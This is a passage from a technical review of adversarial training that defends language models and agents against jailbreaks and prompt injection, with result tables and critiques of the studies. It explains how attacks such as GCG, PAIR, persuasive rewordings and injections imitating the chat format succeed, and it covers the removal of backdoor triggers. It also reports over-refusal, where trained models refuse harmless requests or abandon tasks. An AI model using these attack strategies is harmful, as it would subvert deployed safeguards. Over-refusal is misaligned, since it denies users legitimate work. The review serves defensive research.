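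Fine-tuning on refusals might have made these models safer even without attacks during training, so Xhonneux and colleagues also trained Gemma and Phi-3-Mini with CAPO's loss but no attacks. GCG's success rate fell by 2.5 points on Gemma and rose by 2.5 on Phi-3-Mini, a change of one test case each. With attacks during training, it had fallen by 52.5 and 25 points respectively. The training attacks therefore account for almost all of the gain against GCG on these two models. Xhonneux and colleagues did not run this control for PAIR or for the larger models.

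Training with a single large step in the inner attack also cut GCG's success on Gemma, by 62.5 points, though test scores fell slightly more. Xhonneux and colleagues tested this model only against GCG, so it could be as weak against other attacks as Mądry and colleagues' one-step image models were against PGD.

"Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks" reports a correlation of 0.99 between a model's loss under continuous attack and its loss under GCG, and suggests using continuous attacks in evaluations as a substitute for GCG that takes less compute. The reported p-value of 0.0075 is consistent with a correlation over only four models, all versions of Gemma trained with CAPO at different settings. These models differ mainly in how strong their adversarial training was, so most measures of robustness would rise and fall together. The correlation is therefore not evidence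 that continuous attacks can rank models from different families or predict the results of PAIR attacks. For example, Mistral after CAT resists GCG fairly well but hardly resists PAIR.

### What happened when others repeated the tests

*MixAT* (Dékány, Balauca and colleagues, 2025) tested the published CAT and R2D2 versions of Zephyr on 40 HarmBench requests and found the opposite order. PAIR succeeded 42.5% of the time against CAT and only 7.5% against R2D2. Sampling noise is large with 40 requests, but probably not large enough to explain this, since the 95% interval is about 4% to 23% for the original 10% and about 29% to 58% for the 42.5%. Different settings for PAIR, such as the choice of attacking model, are a more likely cause. Over-refusal may also have helped R2D2, which answered only 30% of a set of simple harmless requests, compared with 97.5% for CAT.

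Zhang, Birrell and colleagues (2026), in *Information Theoretic Adversarial Training of Large Language Models*, retrained models with both methods and averaged the success rates of plain requests, human-written jailbreaks, AutoDAN and GCG. On Mistral 7B, the average was 10% after CAT but 44% after CAPO, and plain harmful requests succeeded against the CAPO model 67.5% of the time. On Llama 2 7B, CAPO's average was 0%. Because CAPO's results vary so much between models, its perfect score on Phi-3-Mini is a poor guide to its performance on others.

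CAT and CAPO give every attacked example the same weight, so a few bad failures can have little effect on the average. Zhang and colleagues' WARDEN method weights each example in proportion to $e^{L/\tau}$, where $L$ is its loss and $\tau$ adjusts during training. At $\tau = 1$, two examples with losses of 1 and 3 get weights of 12% and 88%. The better of two versions lowered CAPO's average on Mistral from 44% to 21% and hardly changed how often the model answered harmless requests. On Zephyr it lowered the average from 23% to 12%, but the model answered only 47.5% of simple harmless requests, down from 97.5%.

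### Why embedding attacks could help against text

Fu and Wang (2026), in *Understanding and Improving Continuous Adversarial Training for LLMs via In-context Learning Theory*, give a mathematical explanation for a much simpler system, the one-layer transformer from Fu, Ding and colleagues' proof about suffix length, with $N$ examples in its prompt. Fu and Wang add an embedding matrix $W$, which turns each raw input into an embedding. During training, the attacker shifts the embeddings by up to $\varepsilon$. At test time, the attacker shifts the last $M$ raw inputs by up to $\rho$. Fu and Wang prove that the error under this test-time attack is at most

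$$\mathcal{O}\left(\frac{(1+M\rho^2/N^2)\,\sum_i \sigma_i^4}{\sigma_{\min}^4+\varepsilon^4}\right)+\mathcal{O}(1)$$

where the $\sigma_i$ are the singular values of $W$, the factors by which it stretches inputs in different directions. The training radius $\varepsilon$ appears only in the denominator, so a larger radius gives a smaller bound on the damage from attacks on the raw input.

This might be true because the matrix $W$ turns a raw change of size $\rho$ into an embedding change of size at most $\sigma_{\max}\rho$. If $\varepsilon$ is at least $\sigma_{\max}\rho$, the training ball contains every embedding change the attacker can produce.

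This argument doesn't carry over directly to a chat model, because an attacker who swaps or adds whole tokens moves far outside the ball, and the proof doesn't cover that case. The $\mathcal{O}(1)$ term also does not shrink as $\varepsilon$ grows, and the bound treats $W$ as fixed, although training with a different $\varepsilon$ could produce a different $W$. The proof shows that robustness can pass from embeddings to inputs, but experiments are needed to measure how far it does so in a language model.

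The bound is smallest when no singular value is very large or very small, so Fu and Wang add a penalty on the variance of the singular values and call the result ER-CAT. They tested it on six models. The table gives each figure for the original model, then after CAT, then after ER-CAT. The win rate is the share of ordinary instructions for which a judge model rates the tested model's answer above an older OpenAI model's, with a correction for answer length.

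| Model | GCG success (%) | PAIR success (%) | Win rate (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna 7B | 84.6 / 12.6 / 16.4 | 64.4 / 7.8 / 16.0 | 76.9 / 36.7 / 65.1 |
| Mistral 7B | 74.6 / 7.4 / 7.6 | 56.0 / 12.2 / 16.2 | 91.0 / 15.8 / 29.1 |
| Llama 2 7B | 41.0 / 23.6 / 15.6 | 24.2 / 13.4 / 4.6 | 86.7 / 67.5 / 65.8 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 11.2 / 3.4 / 2.4 | 41.8 / 5.0 / 3.8 | 86.0 / 45.7 / 29.7 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 71.2 / 20.6 / 16.8 | 46.2 / 15.2 / 13.6 | 91.1 / 77.1 / 74.1 |
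| Gemma 2B | 41.8 / 18.0 / 16.0 | 21.0 / 4.4 / 3.6 | 64.0 / 41.8 / 40.4 |

ER-CAT kept Vicuna much more useful than CAT did and made Llama 2 more robust, but it lowered Llama 3.1's win rate by a further 16 points. The comparison is also confounded, because Fu and Wang gave the adversarial loss a weight of 0.5 in CAT and 0.1 in ER-CAT. The lower weight could by itself explain why Vicuna was more useful and slightly easier to attack with ER-CAT. Changing the strength of the new penalty made little difference. These experiments are good evidence that CAT defends many models against text attacks, but they only weakly support the theory.

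### What a larger radius costs

The bound does not account for the model's usefulness, which a larger radius reduces. Xhonneux and colleagues trained Gemma with CAPO at different radii and measured the attacker's loss under GCG, which is high when GCG cannot make the harmful answer likely. At one end of the range, the loss was about 14.9 and the model scored zero on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge. Guessing would score 25%, so the model had presumably stopped answering. At the other end, the loss was close to zero and the MMLU score was about 39%, the same as before training.

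The main text links larger radii to more robustness and less utility. An appendix states the opposite, probably by mistake, since a radius of zero amounts to no attack and the training without attacks brought no robustness. The target in CAPO's loss has a similar effect. Lowering $\beta$ from 0.5 towards zero requires a wider gap between the safe and harmful answers, which raised the attacker's loss from 0.8 to 6.1 but lowered MMLU from 38% to 25%.

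Knowledge tests can miss much of the harm CAT does to a model's usefulness. In Xhonneux and colleagues' experiments, CAT lowered Mistral's MMLU score by less than four points. In Fu and Wang's experiments, which used a newer version of Mistral and a radius of 0.05, it cut the win rate on ordinary instructions from 91% to 16%. A model can still answer multiple-choice questions correctly after it has become terse or quick to refuse in conversation.

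Developers can also adjust the trade-off after training. Dékány and colleagues multiplied the LoRA correction by a factor $\lambda$, where 0 gives the original model and 1 gives the fully trained one. Attack success fell steadily as $\lambda$ rose, but above 1 the models lost much of their usefulness because they refused too often. For the training method Dékány and colleagues propose, values between 0.5 and 1 kept good robustness with little loss of usefulness.

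As a check, Xhonneux and colleagues simulated an attacker who has a model's weights and can shift the embeddings without limit. This attack broke every model, including the adversarially trained ones, regardless of the radius used in training.

### Moving the attack into the hidden layers

The embeddings are only the first set of numbers in a language model. Each layer turns them into new ones, the hidden states, and latent adversarial training (LAT) attacks these instead. Casper, Schulze and colleagues (2024), in *Defending Against Unforeseen Failure Modes with Latent Adversarial Training*, split the model into early layers $f_{\theta_1}$ and later layers $g_{\theta_2}$ and insert the attack between them:

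$$\min_\theta \sum_i \max_{\|\delta_i\|\le\varepsilon} L\big(g_{\theta_2}(f_{\theta_1}(x_i)+\delta_i),\,y_i\big)$$

One reason to train on perturbed hidden states is to fix failures that developers haven't foreseen. Hidden states represent concepts more abstractly than words or pixels do, so a small perturbation there may trigger a bad behaviour even if nobody knows an input that would. This reason applies even if no real attacker is expected to reach the hidden states.

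The evidence for this was mixed. On images, Casper and colleagues measured the trade-off between ordinary accuracy and robustness to 18 kinds of attack not used in training. Training with hidden-state attacks improved this trade-off 68% more than training with pixel attacks. On a text classifier, the advantage of hidden-state attacks over embedding attacks was only about 1%. Casper and colleagues also trained Llama 2 7B to produce a fixed nonsense reply to certain trigger words, then tried to remove these backdoors by training on clean text. Hidden-state attacks worked better with one dataset and embedding attacks with another. In some configurations, both kinds of attack made the backdoor harder to remove. The researchers did not test jailbreaks.

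Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs*, gave the attacker a specific goal. Casper and colleagues' attacker only tries to make the right answer less likely, whereas this one steers the model towards a given harmful answer, as in CAT. For Llama 2 7B, it shifts the hidden states at layers 8, 16, 24 and 30 together, and only at the tokens of the prompt. Sheshadri and colleagues added these attacks to embedding attacks and to refusal training, which uses a toward and an away loss on unattacked requests. These are the success rates on Llama 3 8B:

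| Attack | Original (%) | Refusal training (%) | With embedding and hidden-state attacks (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain request | 8.6 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| PAIR | 8.9 | 14.3 | 3.3 |
| Prefilling (attacker writes the start of the reply) | 48.8 | 13.5 | 6.8 |
| AutoPrompt (token search) | 15.1 | 1.0 | 0.0 |
| GCG | 19.7 | 3.9 | 0.9 |
| Many example dialogues plus GCG | 16.5 | 3.3 | 0.0 |

The full combination did best, and general ability fell only slightly, from 63.8% to 61.3% on MMLU. But refusal training alone stopped most of the GCG attacks, unlike in Xhonneux and colleagues' control. The two experiments used different models, losses and training data, so the control does not show that training without attacks is always useless. Sheshadri and colleagues did not test embedding attacks alone on Llama 3, so the separate contribution of the hidden layers is unknown. The true success rates may be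 lower than those in the table, because they estimate that in some cases most of the replies their automatic grader called harmful were false positives.

The clearest gain was on backdoors. Sheshadri and colleagues took five models that would give harmful help when a prompt contained a secret trigger, and trained them without knowing the trigger. A separate model scored the replies, giving safer ones higher scores. With the trigger present, one of the five models scored −6.95 initially, −1.27 after ordinary preference training, and 2.78 after preference training with hidden-state attacks. The other four also improved far more with the attacks than without them.

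LAT is hard to set up because, as both teams report, results depend heavily on the choice of layers and the size of the perturbation. Dékány and colleagues ran the published code on Llama 3 8B and could not match the published model. At least one of their seven attacks succeeded on 67.5% of requests with their copy, compared with 40% for the original. He, Lin and colleagues have since reduced the compute that LAT needs for classifiers (*Efficient LLM Adversarial Training via Low-Rank Defense and Circuit-Guided Surrogates*, 2026).

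### Moving the centre of the ball

CAT searches a small region around each harmful request in its training data. A persuasive rewording of the same request can lie far outside that region, so a model that has learned to resist attacks within it may still comply with the rewording. This would explain why PAIR often succeeds where GCG fails.

MixAT, the method in Dékány and colleagues' paper, therefore places some of the balls around rewordings. For half of the training batches, it first rewrites the harmful request with one of 40 persuasion strategies and then runs the embedding attack on the result. The allowed set becomes

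$$\mathcal{S}_{\text{MixAT}}(x) = \{\,x'+\delta \;:\; x'\in\mathcal{R}(x),\ \|\delta\|_2\le\varepsilon\,\}$$

where $\mathcal{R}(x)$ is the set of rewordings. The other batches use the plain request.

Dékány and colleagues count a request as broken if at least one of seven attacks succeeds on it. This is stricter than averaging over the attacks, because different attacks tend to work on different requests. They also checked for over-refusal with XSTest, a set of 250 harmless requests that look suspicious. Each cell in this table gives the percentage of requests broken, then the percentage of XSTest requests that the model answered.

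| Training | Zephyr 7B | Llama 3 8B | Qwen2.5 14B | Qwen2.5 32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 / 98.8 | 90 / 98.0 | 100 / 99.2 | 100 / 98.8 |
| CAT | 67.5 / 50.0 | 82.5 / 48.4 | 92.5 / 52.4 | 82.5 / 42.0 |
| Rewordings only | 77.5 / 94.0 | 70 / 84.4 | 85 / 71.6 | 100 / 92.0 |
| MixAT | 15 / 74.0 | 25 / 40.0 | 15 / 40.4 | 7.5 / 47.2 |
| MixAT with some GCG | 7.5 / 56.4 | 15 / 47.6 | 5 / 46.8 | not tested |

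Training on reworded requests or embedding attacks alone gives little protection, but combining them gives much more. Starting the embedding attack from the reworded request also matters. When a variant trained on the two in separate batches, attacks still succeeded on 22.5% of requests for Zephyr and 37.5% for Llama 3. Dékány and colleagues also found that computing all the training attacks in advance on the original model, instead of updating them as the model changed, roughly doubled the share of requests on which attacks succeeded for both models.

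Three of the four models trained with MixAT refused more than half of the harmless requests in XSTest. Models trained with CAT refused about as many and were far less robust, so MixAT is the better choice, but a developer would have to decide whether users would accept a model that refuses so often. GCG remained MixAT's main weakness, with a success rate of 22.5% on Llama 3. Replacing a tenth of the training examples with GCG attacks reduced this to 2.5%, but made the slow token search necessary again.

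Hu, Dornbusch and colleagues (2026) take the same idea further in *Closing the Distribution Gap in Adversarial Training for LLMs*, which shares two authors with the CAT paper. They point out that adversarially trained models still comply with harmful requests written in the past tense or in another language. These attacks need no optimiser and work because the training data contained too few ways of phrasing a request.

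Hu and colleagues' method, distributional adversarial training (DAT), generates other ways of asking with a diffusion language model, which can fill in missing text at any position. They give the model a harmful answer and have it write requests that would lead to that answer. They generate 1,000 requests for each of 100 behaviours, keep the 16 per behaviour that work best against the target model, and run CAT on the resulting 1,600. They also remove the limit on the perturbation's radius, so the attack is limited only by its number of steps. They report considerably higher robustness than with CAT, LAT or MixAT.

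Hu and colleagues also prove that training on generated requests comes close to training on all real ones if the generator imitates real requests well enough. Nobody can check that condition directly because no one has the full distribution of what people might ask. DAT still starts from a fixed list of harmful answers, so it covers more ways of asking for the same things but may not protect against harms missing from the list.

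## Training agents to ignore injected instructions

An agent that reads an injected instruction has to ignore it and still finish the user's task, so its training needs a different goal from jailbreak training. Training on a larger set of attacks may not make the agent more robust, and an agent that is harder to hijack may complete fewer of its ordinary tasks.

### Why refusal is no solution

If an agent stopped work whenever a document looked suspicious, anyone able to email the user could disable it. Filters that discard suspicious tool outputs can also keep an agent from finishing its task. He et al. tested one such filter, PromptGuard, with the small open model Qwen3-4B, using injections that imitate the model's own chat format. The filter reduced the attack success rate from 46.2% to 0.2%. But the agent completed the user's task in only 16.2% of the attacked cases, compared with 31.9%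 without any defence, because the discarded text also contained data it needed.

He and colleagues express both aims in a single reward for each attempt at an attacked task:

$$r = U\,(1-A)$$

$U$ is 1 if the agent completes the user's task and 0 otherwise, and $A$ is 1 if it carries out the injected task and 0 otherwise. The reward is 1 only when $U = 1$ and $A = 0$. An agent that refuses gets 0, the same as one that obeys the attacker. On tasks without an injection, the reward is $U$.

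### Imitation, preferences and rewards

The simplest way to train for this goal is supervised fine-tuning. The trainer runs the original agent on a clean task and records its actions. Then the trainer plants an injection in one of the tool outputs and trains the model to act as if it weren't there, by minimising

$$-\sum_{t} \log f_\theta(a_t \mid H'_t)$$

where $a_t$ is the recorded action at step $t$ and $H'_t$ is everything the agent has seen and done by then, including the injection.

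StruQ, a defence by Chen, Piet and colleagues, uses this kind of supervised fine-tuning. It also separates trusted instructions from untrusted data with special delimiters, and removes any copies of those delimiters from the data so that an attacker can't insert a fake boundary.

Chen, Zharmagambetov and colleagues (2024), in *SecAlign*, kept the delimiters and the filter but replaced imitation with preference training. Each training example contains an input $x$ with an injection, a good answer $y_w$ that responds to the user, and a bad answer $y_l$ that responds to the injection. The loss is

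$$-\log \sigma(\beta h), \qquad h = \log\frac{f_\theta(y_w \mid x)}{f_{\theta_0}(y_w \mid x)} - \log\frac{f_\theta(y_l \mid x)}{f_{\theta_0}(y_l \mid x)}$$

where $\sigma$ is the logistic function and $h$ is nearly the same measure of preference as in CAPO. CAPO aims for a fixed value of $h$, while this loss keeps rewarding a larger one, but less and less. Preference training usually needs people to say which answer is better. SecAlign doesn't, because the good answer is always the one to the user's instruction.

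*Meta-SecAlign* (2025), from the same group, changed how the examples are made:

1. Take two ordinary examples, each with an instruction and some data.
2. Insert the second example into the data of the first, at a random position, using a handwritten attack template.
3. Let the original model answer the first example without the injection. This is the good answer.
4. Let it answer the second example alone. This is the bad answer.
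5. Train on these triples with the preference loss.

Because the model writes both answers itself, training doesn't also push it towards someone else's style. The random position probably keeps the model from learning to ignore the end of the data, which it could do if the injection always came last. Howe and colleagues' classifiers seem to have learned a similar shortcut, ignoring odd endings.

None of these three defences searches for attacks during training, yet *May I have your Attention?* (2025) reports that SecAlign resists nearly all injections optimised with GCG. By contrast, when Jain and colleagues trained a chat model on handwritten attacks, it gained almost no protection against optimised ones. The delimiters may explain the difference, since they mark which text to distrust however the attacker words it. However, the same paper breaks defences of this type with attacks designed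 around the model's architecture.

In reinforcement learning, the agent attempts attacked tasks itself, and each attempt is scored with the reward $r$. A common version, GRPO, compares several attempts at the same task. If two of six attempts earn a 1 and the rest earn a 0, the average is 0.33 and the standard deviation is 0.47. Each success gets a score of (1 − 0.33) / 0.47 = 1.41 and each failure gets −0.71, and training makes the actions in the successful attempts more likely. An agent may take dozens of steps, and a recorded run doesn't show it what to do once it departs from the recording. With reinforcement learning, it also learns from the results of its own mistakes.

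### More attacks without more robustness

Developers increasingly use a second language model that learns to write the attacks for training. A study by He and colleagues tested whether a more successful attacker also produces better training data. It used two published attackers, RL-Hammer and the one from *PISmith* (Yin, Geng and colleagues, 2026). Both learn by reinforcement learning, with a reward for each injection that the agent follows.

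Each attacker trained for 250 steps on 560 pairs of a user task and an injected task, and He and colleagues kept every injection that worked. Against Qwen3-4B, PISmith succeeded at least once on 68.75% of the pairs and RL-Hammer on 33.39%. He and colleagues then trained fresh agents on each attacker's successful injections and tested them on AgentDojo with three attacks not in the training data. One was the fixed attack that imitates the chat format. The other two, TAP and a genetic search, revise their injections over about 250 attempts per case.

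Each cell in the table gives the success rate of the strongest of the three attacks, then the share of clean tasks the agent completed. Without adversarial training, Qwen3-4B completed 61.9% of clean tasks and Llama 3.1 8B completed 40.2%. The last column is for PIPETTE-Red, He and colleagues' own attacker.

| Model and training | RL-Hammer attacks (%) | PISmith attacks (%) | PIPETTE-Red attacks (%) |
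|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, reinforcement learning | 27.5 / 54.6 | 47.5 / 60.8 | 20.0 / 59.8 |
| Qwen3-4B, supervised | 15.0 / 49.5 | 12.5 / 53.6 | 2.5 / 58.8 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, reinforcement learning | 25.0 / 29.9 | 27.5 / 25.8 | 10.0 / 35.1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, supervised | 15.0 / 15.5 | 20.0 / 16.5 | 5.0 / 29.9 |

PISmith supplied 7,132 attacks for Qwen3-4B, and RL-Hammer supplied 4,282. Yet after reinforcement learning, attacks succeeded 47.5% of the time against the agent trained on PISmith's larger collection, compared with 27.5% for the agent trained on RL-Hammer's. PISmith's collection also gave the worse result in both Llama experiments.

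These rates come from only 40 cases. He and colleagues used a fixed rule to select them from cases where a prewritten attack had already beaten the undefended Qwen3-4B, so they are harder than AgentDojo as a whole. The largest gap is 19 cases versus 11. A two-proportion test that treats the two groups as independent gives p ≈ 0.065, so if the collections were equally good, a gap at least this large would appear in about one in 15 experiments.

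Both agents faced the same 40 cases, so a paired test would be more suitable, but its result depends on how many failures they share. The p-value would be about 0.008 if all of one agent's 11 failures were among the other's 19, and about 0.2 if none were. The other three gaps are one or two cases each, and one of them favours PISmith. The experiment gives good reason to doubt that more attacks always help, but it is weak evidence that PISmith's larger collection did harm.

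### Many wordings of a few strategies

He and colleagues suspect that the attackers found a few strategies that worked and reused them. One such strategy is to claim that the user's task is already finished. An agent trained on a thousand versions of this claim may learn to ignore it but still follow an injection that poses as an item on its to-do list.

The developers of both attackers had tried to prevent such repetition, but they measured variety by wording. PISmith encourages randomness in token choice, and mostly stops once attacks begin to work. RL-Hammer can reward injections for differing from one another as text, but its developers reported that an attacker can earn this reward by changing capital letters or adding irrelevant sentences.

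To measure variety in strategy, He and colleagues had a small language model describe how each successful injection redirects the agent, leaving out names, account numbers and other details of the task. They turned the descriptions into vectors, the columns of a matrix $X$, and solved

$$\min_{D,\,\Gamma}\; \tfrac{1}{2}\,\lVert X - D\,\Gamma\rVert^2 + \alpha\,\lVert\Gamma\rVert_1$$

The columns of $D$ are 32 basic strategies, and $\Gamma$ records how much of each one goes into each description. The second term keeps most of those amounts at or near zero, so a few strategies must account for each attack. For a new attack, another language model grades how completely the closest known strategies explain it, and this grade $E$ runs from 0 (almost nothing) to 1 (everything).

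If an attacker keeps finding useful strategies, the ones it has collected should explain unfamiliar attacks increasingly well. On the attack that imitates the chat format, RL-Hammer's score levelled off near 0.20 for Qwen3-4B and 0.35 for Llama. PISmith's score stayed flat or fell after the early steps.

PIPETTE-Red adds a coverage reward to the usual reward for success:

$$r_{\text{cov}} = A\,(1-E)$$

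A successful attack earns no extra reward if known strategies fully explain it, and an extra 0.75 if $E = 0.25$. A failed attack earns nothing, however original it is, so the attacker can't gain reward by writing nonsense. Every 25 steps, He and colleagues rebuild the list of strategies to include new discoveries, so that repeating them no longer earns extra reward.

With this reward, the score on the unfamiliar attack reached about 0.60 for Qwen3-4B and 0.77 for Llama. The agents trained on PIPETTE-Red's attacks also had the lowest attack success rate in every row of the table.

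This fits the explanation but does not show that variety is the cause, because PIPETTE-Red also produced the largest collections (8,299 attacks for Qwen3-4B and 2,112 for Llama) and trained on 12 task pairs per step, while the other attackers trained on four. A cleaner test would train agents on equally large samples from each collection. He et al. also have not checked the grading model against human judgement, and they say that low variety may not be the only cause.

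OpenAI ran into the same problem on a much larger scale. It had noted in earlier work that automated attackers often repeat known strategies or produce new ones that don't work. *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo et al., 2026) describes an attacker that OpenAI trained against its own models. The attacker often settled on a narrow class of attacks when it faced a single defender, but it had to probe each defender when it faced many with different weaknesses. An early version trained against nine models found attacks on one model that often failed on the other eight.

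Wallace and colleagues also found that defenders trained against an attacker that kept learning became more robust, and did so faster, than those trained against a fixed one. A learning attacker produces attacks that are both stronger and more varied, so this comparison doesn't separate the effects of strength and variety either. For jailbreaks, MixAT's gain from combining reworded requests with embedding attacks also suggests that variety helps. These results make variety a sensible goal, although nobody has yet measured its effect with the number and strength of attacks held fixed.

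### What agents lose in training

The second figure in each cell of the table shows how training affected performance on clean tasks. Llama completed 39 of 97 clean tasks (40.2%) before training and 15 or 16 (about 16%) after supervised training on RL-Hammer's or PISmith's attacks. After reinforcement learning on the same attacks, it completed between 26% and 30%. Qwen3-4B's completion rate fell less than Llama's, and training on PIPETTE-Red's attacks lowered Llama's rate less than training on the other attacks did.

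Part of the robustness in the supervised rows may therefore come from agents being unable to carry out the attacker's task. He and colleagues suggest that supervised training teaches some agents to abandon a task whenever a document contains anything phrased as a command, as ordinary emails often do.

Defences by other groups show similar losses. In He and colleagues' tests, the published Meta-SecAlign version of Llama completed 29.9% of clean tasks, down from 40.2%. SecOPD, which trains an agent to match a copy of itself that sees the same data without the injection, lowered the larger Qwen3.6-27B's completion rate from 93.8% to 84.5%. Yin and colleagues tested eight defences on tasks such as question answering and conclude that the best existing ones cannot combine high usefulness with resistance to adaptive attacks.

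Reinforcement learning with $r$ alone still hurts performance because the reward carries so little information. An agent that ignores the injection but stops one step too early gets the same 0 as one that obeys the attacker, although the two need opposite corrections. PIPETTE-Blue, a training method from He and colleagues, gives more detailed feedback in two ways.

The first is a reasoning routine in which the agent checks, before each action, whether the latest tool output contains any instruction and whether every tool call it plans serves the user's task. The agent may use data from a document to pursue the user's goal, but may not take a new goal from it. It learns the routine's format from 384 examples that the original model wrote, and then earns a reward when another model judges that it made both checks.

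The other addition gives credit to single tokens. During training, the developer knows exactly which text is the injection, so the model can score its own output twice: once with a hint $z^+$ to ignore that text and once with a hint $z^-$ to follow it. Each token $y_j$ gets

$$r_{\text{tok}}(y_j) = \log \frac{f_\theta(y_j \mid H', z^+, y_{<j})}{f_\theta(y_j \mid H', z^-, y_{<j})}$$

where $y_{<j}$ stands for the tokens before it. Suppose the agent starts a call to the user's calendar with a token that has a probability of 0.6 under the first hint and 0.1 under the second. Its value is log 6 ≈ 1.8, so training makes the token more likely. A token that starts the attacker's task would get a negative value. He and colleagues subtract the batch average, limit the size of the result and add a tenth of it to the score for the whole attempt. The hints are absent when the agent is in use, so it has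 to learn to manage without them.

On Qwen3-4B, He and colleagues added these parts one at a time, using PIPETTE-Red's attacks. The figures under attack are for the attack that imitates the chat format.

| Training | Attack success (%) | User's task completed under attack (%) | Clean tasks completed (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 46.2 | 31.9 | 61.9 |
| Reward $r$ only | 3.6 | 45.5 | 59.8 |
| With the two checks | 2.4 | 56.9 | 60.8 |
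| With the checks and token credit | 1.4 | 58.1 | 64.9 |

The plain reward provides most of the protection against the attack, and the two checks mainly help the agent finish the user's task while under attack. The last column varies by only five tasks out of 97, so it is better evidence that PIPETTE-Blue preserves the agent's capability than that it improves it.

### Results under adaptive search

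He and colleagues tested the complete method on three models, using TAP and the genetic search as attackers. Each attacker sees everything the agent does and revises its injection until it succeeds or runs out of attempts.

| Model | Defence | TAP success (%) | Genetic search success (%) | User's task completed under genetic search (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | none | 7.5 | 17.5 | 32.5 |
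| | Meta-SecAlign | 2.5 | 12.5 | 17.5 |
| | PIPETTE | 0 | 2.5 | 30.0 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | none | 40.0 | 70.0 | 97.5 |
| | SecOPD | 15.0 | 30.0 | 92.5 |
| | PIPETTE | 2.5 | 5.0 | 90.0 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | developer's own training | 50.0 | 92.5 | 85.0 |
| | PIPETTE | 5.0 | 10.0 | 82.5 |

Attack success rates against PIPETTE range from 0% to 10%. On GPT-OSS-20B, PIPETTE cut the genetic search's successes from 37 of 40 cases to 4, a drop far too large to be chance. The evidence that PIPETTE is more robust than Meta-SecAlign is weaker, since the genetic search succeeded in five cases against Meta-SecAlign and one against PIPETTE. Prewritten attacks would not have distinguished the two defences, because both kept the average success rate on AgentDojo below 1%.

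These samples are small, so even zero successes in 40 cases is compatible with a true rate of up to about 9%, and four in 40 is compatible with a rate from about 3% to 24%. He and colleagues did not report this test for the complete method on Qwen3-4B, the model on which the two earlier collections had differed most.

The comparison with other defences also favours PIPETTE somewhat, because its training tasks come from AgentDyn, an extension of AgentDojo that shares some of AgentDojo's tools and has a few injected tasks with similar goals. Meta-SecAlign was trained on ordinary instructions.

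The attackers were also weaker than the threat model allows. He and colleagues assume that an attacker knows the defence, but both searches used their standard prompts, with no information about PIPETTE. The model that wrote the injections had only 4 billion parameters. An attacker with a stronger model could target the two checks directly, for example by making the injected task look like part of the user's request. PIPETTE also generates its attacks against the original agent only, so it can't find weaknesses that appear during training.

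### What developers report about deployed agents

OpenAI and Anthropic both train their commercial agents on injections. *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (OpenAI, 2025) describes an automated attacker for the company's browser agent. The attacker proposes an injection, observes how a simulated agent responds and revises the injection several times. It can also read the agent's reasoning, which OpenAI does not show to outsiders. After the attacker found a new class of attacks, OpenAI trained the agent on cases where it had failed and released the new version to all Atlas users. OpenAI published no success rates and wrote that prompt injection is "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'".

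In July 2026, Wallace and colleagues described GPT-Red, an attacker that OpenAI trained with about as much compute as the reinforcement learning stage of a recent GPT-5 model. OpenAI then used GPT-Red's injections to train GPT-5.6. Defenders earned rewards for resisting the attack and completing the original task, as in He and colleagues' formula.

GPT-5.6's apparent robustness depends on how closely the test resembles its training. According to OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (2026), a post that accompanied the paper, the model fails on 0.05% of GPT-Red's direct injections, in which the user tries to override the developer's instructions. Fewer than 4% of GPT-Red's attacks on the model succeeded in scenarios from a public competition on indirect injection.

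Wallace and colleagues also built harder tests. They trained GPT-5.6 on the weaker half of GPT-Red's attacks and tested it on the stronger half, and they kept some datasets and all agentic coding tasks out of its training. The model resisted between just over 50% and 89% of attacks on these tests. Labeling errors account for some of the failures, but the gap between failure rates of 0.05% and more than 10% gives readers good reason to check which attacks a published figure covers.

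OpenAI says that the training did not affect ordinary capabilities or make the model refuse more legitimate requests. If so, it avoided the losses that He and colleagues saw in small open models. A larger model may have more capacity to learn to ignore injected instructions while keeping its other abilities, or it may help that OpenAI mixes these attacks into much broader training. Neither explanation has been tested directly.

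OpenAI continued this training for its next major model, GPT-6 Astra. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that the share of indirect injections resisted rose from 96.23% to 99.79% in tests based on GPT-Red. The outside firm Gray Swan used 1,810 attacks from its own competitions to estimate the chance that at least one of 15 attempts succeeds, which was 8.5% for GPT-6 Astra and 27.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Both tests show a large improvement, but the remaining risk is much higher in Gray Swan's, partly because it counts repeated attempts and partly because its attacks did not come from OpenAI's own attacker.

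Anthropic reported in November 2025 that it trains Claude for browser use by planting injections in simulated web pages and rewarding the model for recognising them and not complying. An attacker that combined known techniques and had 100 attempts in each environment succeeded with 8.0% of the attacks that reached Claude Opus 4.5, compared with 13.8% for Sonnet 4.5. With additional safeguards around the model, the rate for Opus 4.5 fell to 1.4%, which Anthropic still called a "meaningful risk".

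Anthropic has since built a library of attacks from automated attackers, outside testers and real use. It adds each new attack that succeeds against a current model and uses the library to train later models. Anthropic's 2026 post *Claude in Chrome is generally available* says that no attack in an earlier test succeeded against newer models such as Claude Opus 5, so the company replaced that test with stronger attacks from professional testers. Without extra safeguards, the stronger attacks succeeded 17.6% of the time against Opus 4.5 and 3.8% of the time against Opus 5.

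The safeguards of November 2025 cut successful attacks by more than four fifths on the original test, but against the new attacks they lowered the success rate for Opus 4.5 only from 17.6% to 16.7%. A defence can therefore seem effective until the attacks change, whether it is built into the model or added around it. With the newer safeguards, no attack succeeded against Opus 5.

The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports a further result from the model's system card. On a Gray Swan test, the attack success rate after 15 attempts was 2.0% for Opus 5 and 5.5% for its predecessor, Opus 4.8. GPT-6 Astra may have faced a different set of attacks, so the two companies' figures can't be used to rank their models.

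These figures also don't show how much of the progress comes from adversarial training, because each new model differs from the last in size, data and general ability, and neither company has published results for the same model trained without the attacks. The small models from He and colleagues provide that comparison. Google came closer to it for deployed agents when it compared training with prompting as defences for Gemini.

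## Image and vision-language models: training the weights or only the prompt

Image researchers have trained many network designs both with and without attacks, so the effect of adversarial training is easier to isolate in image models than in commercial agents. They have also tried a method between training the model and prompting it, which keeps the model's weights fixed and trains only a few numbers in its prompt.

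### Why the models stayed small

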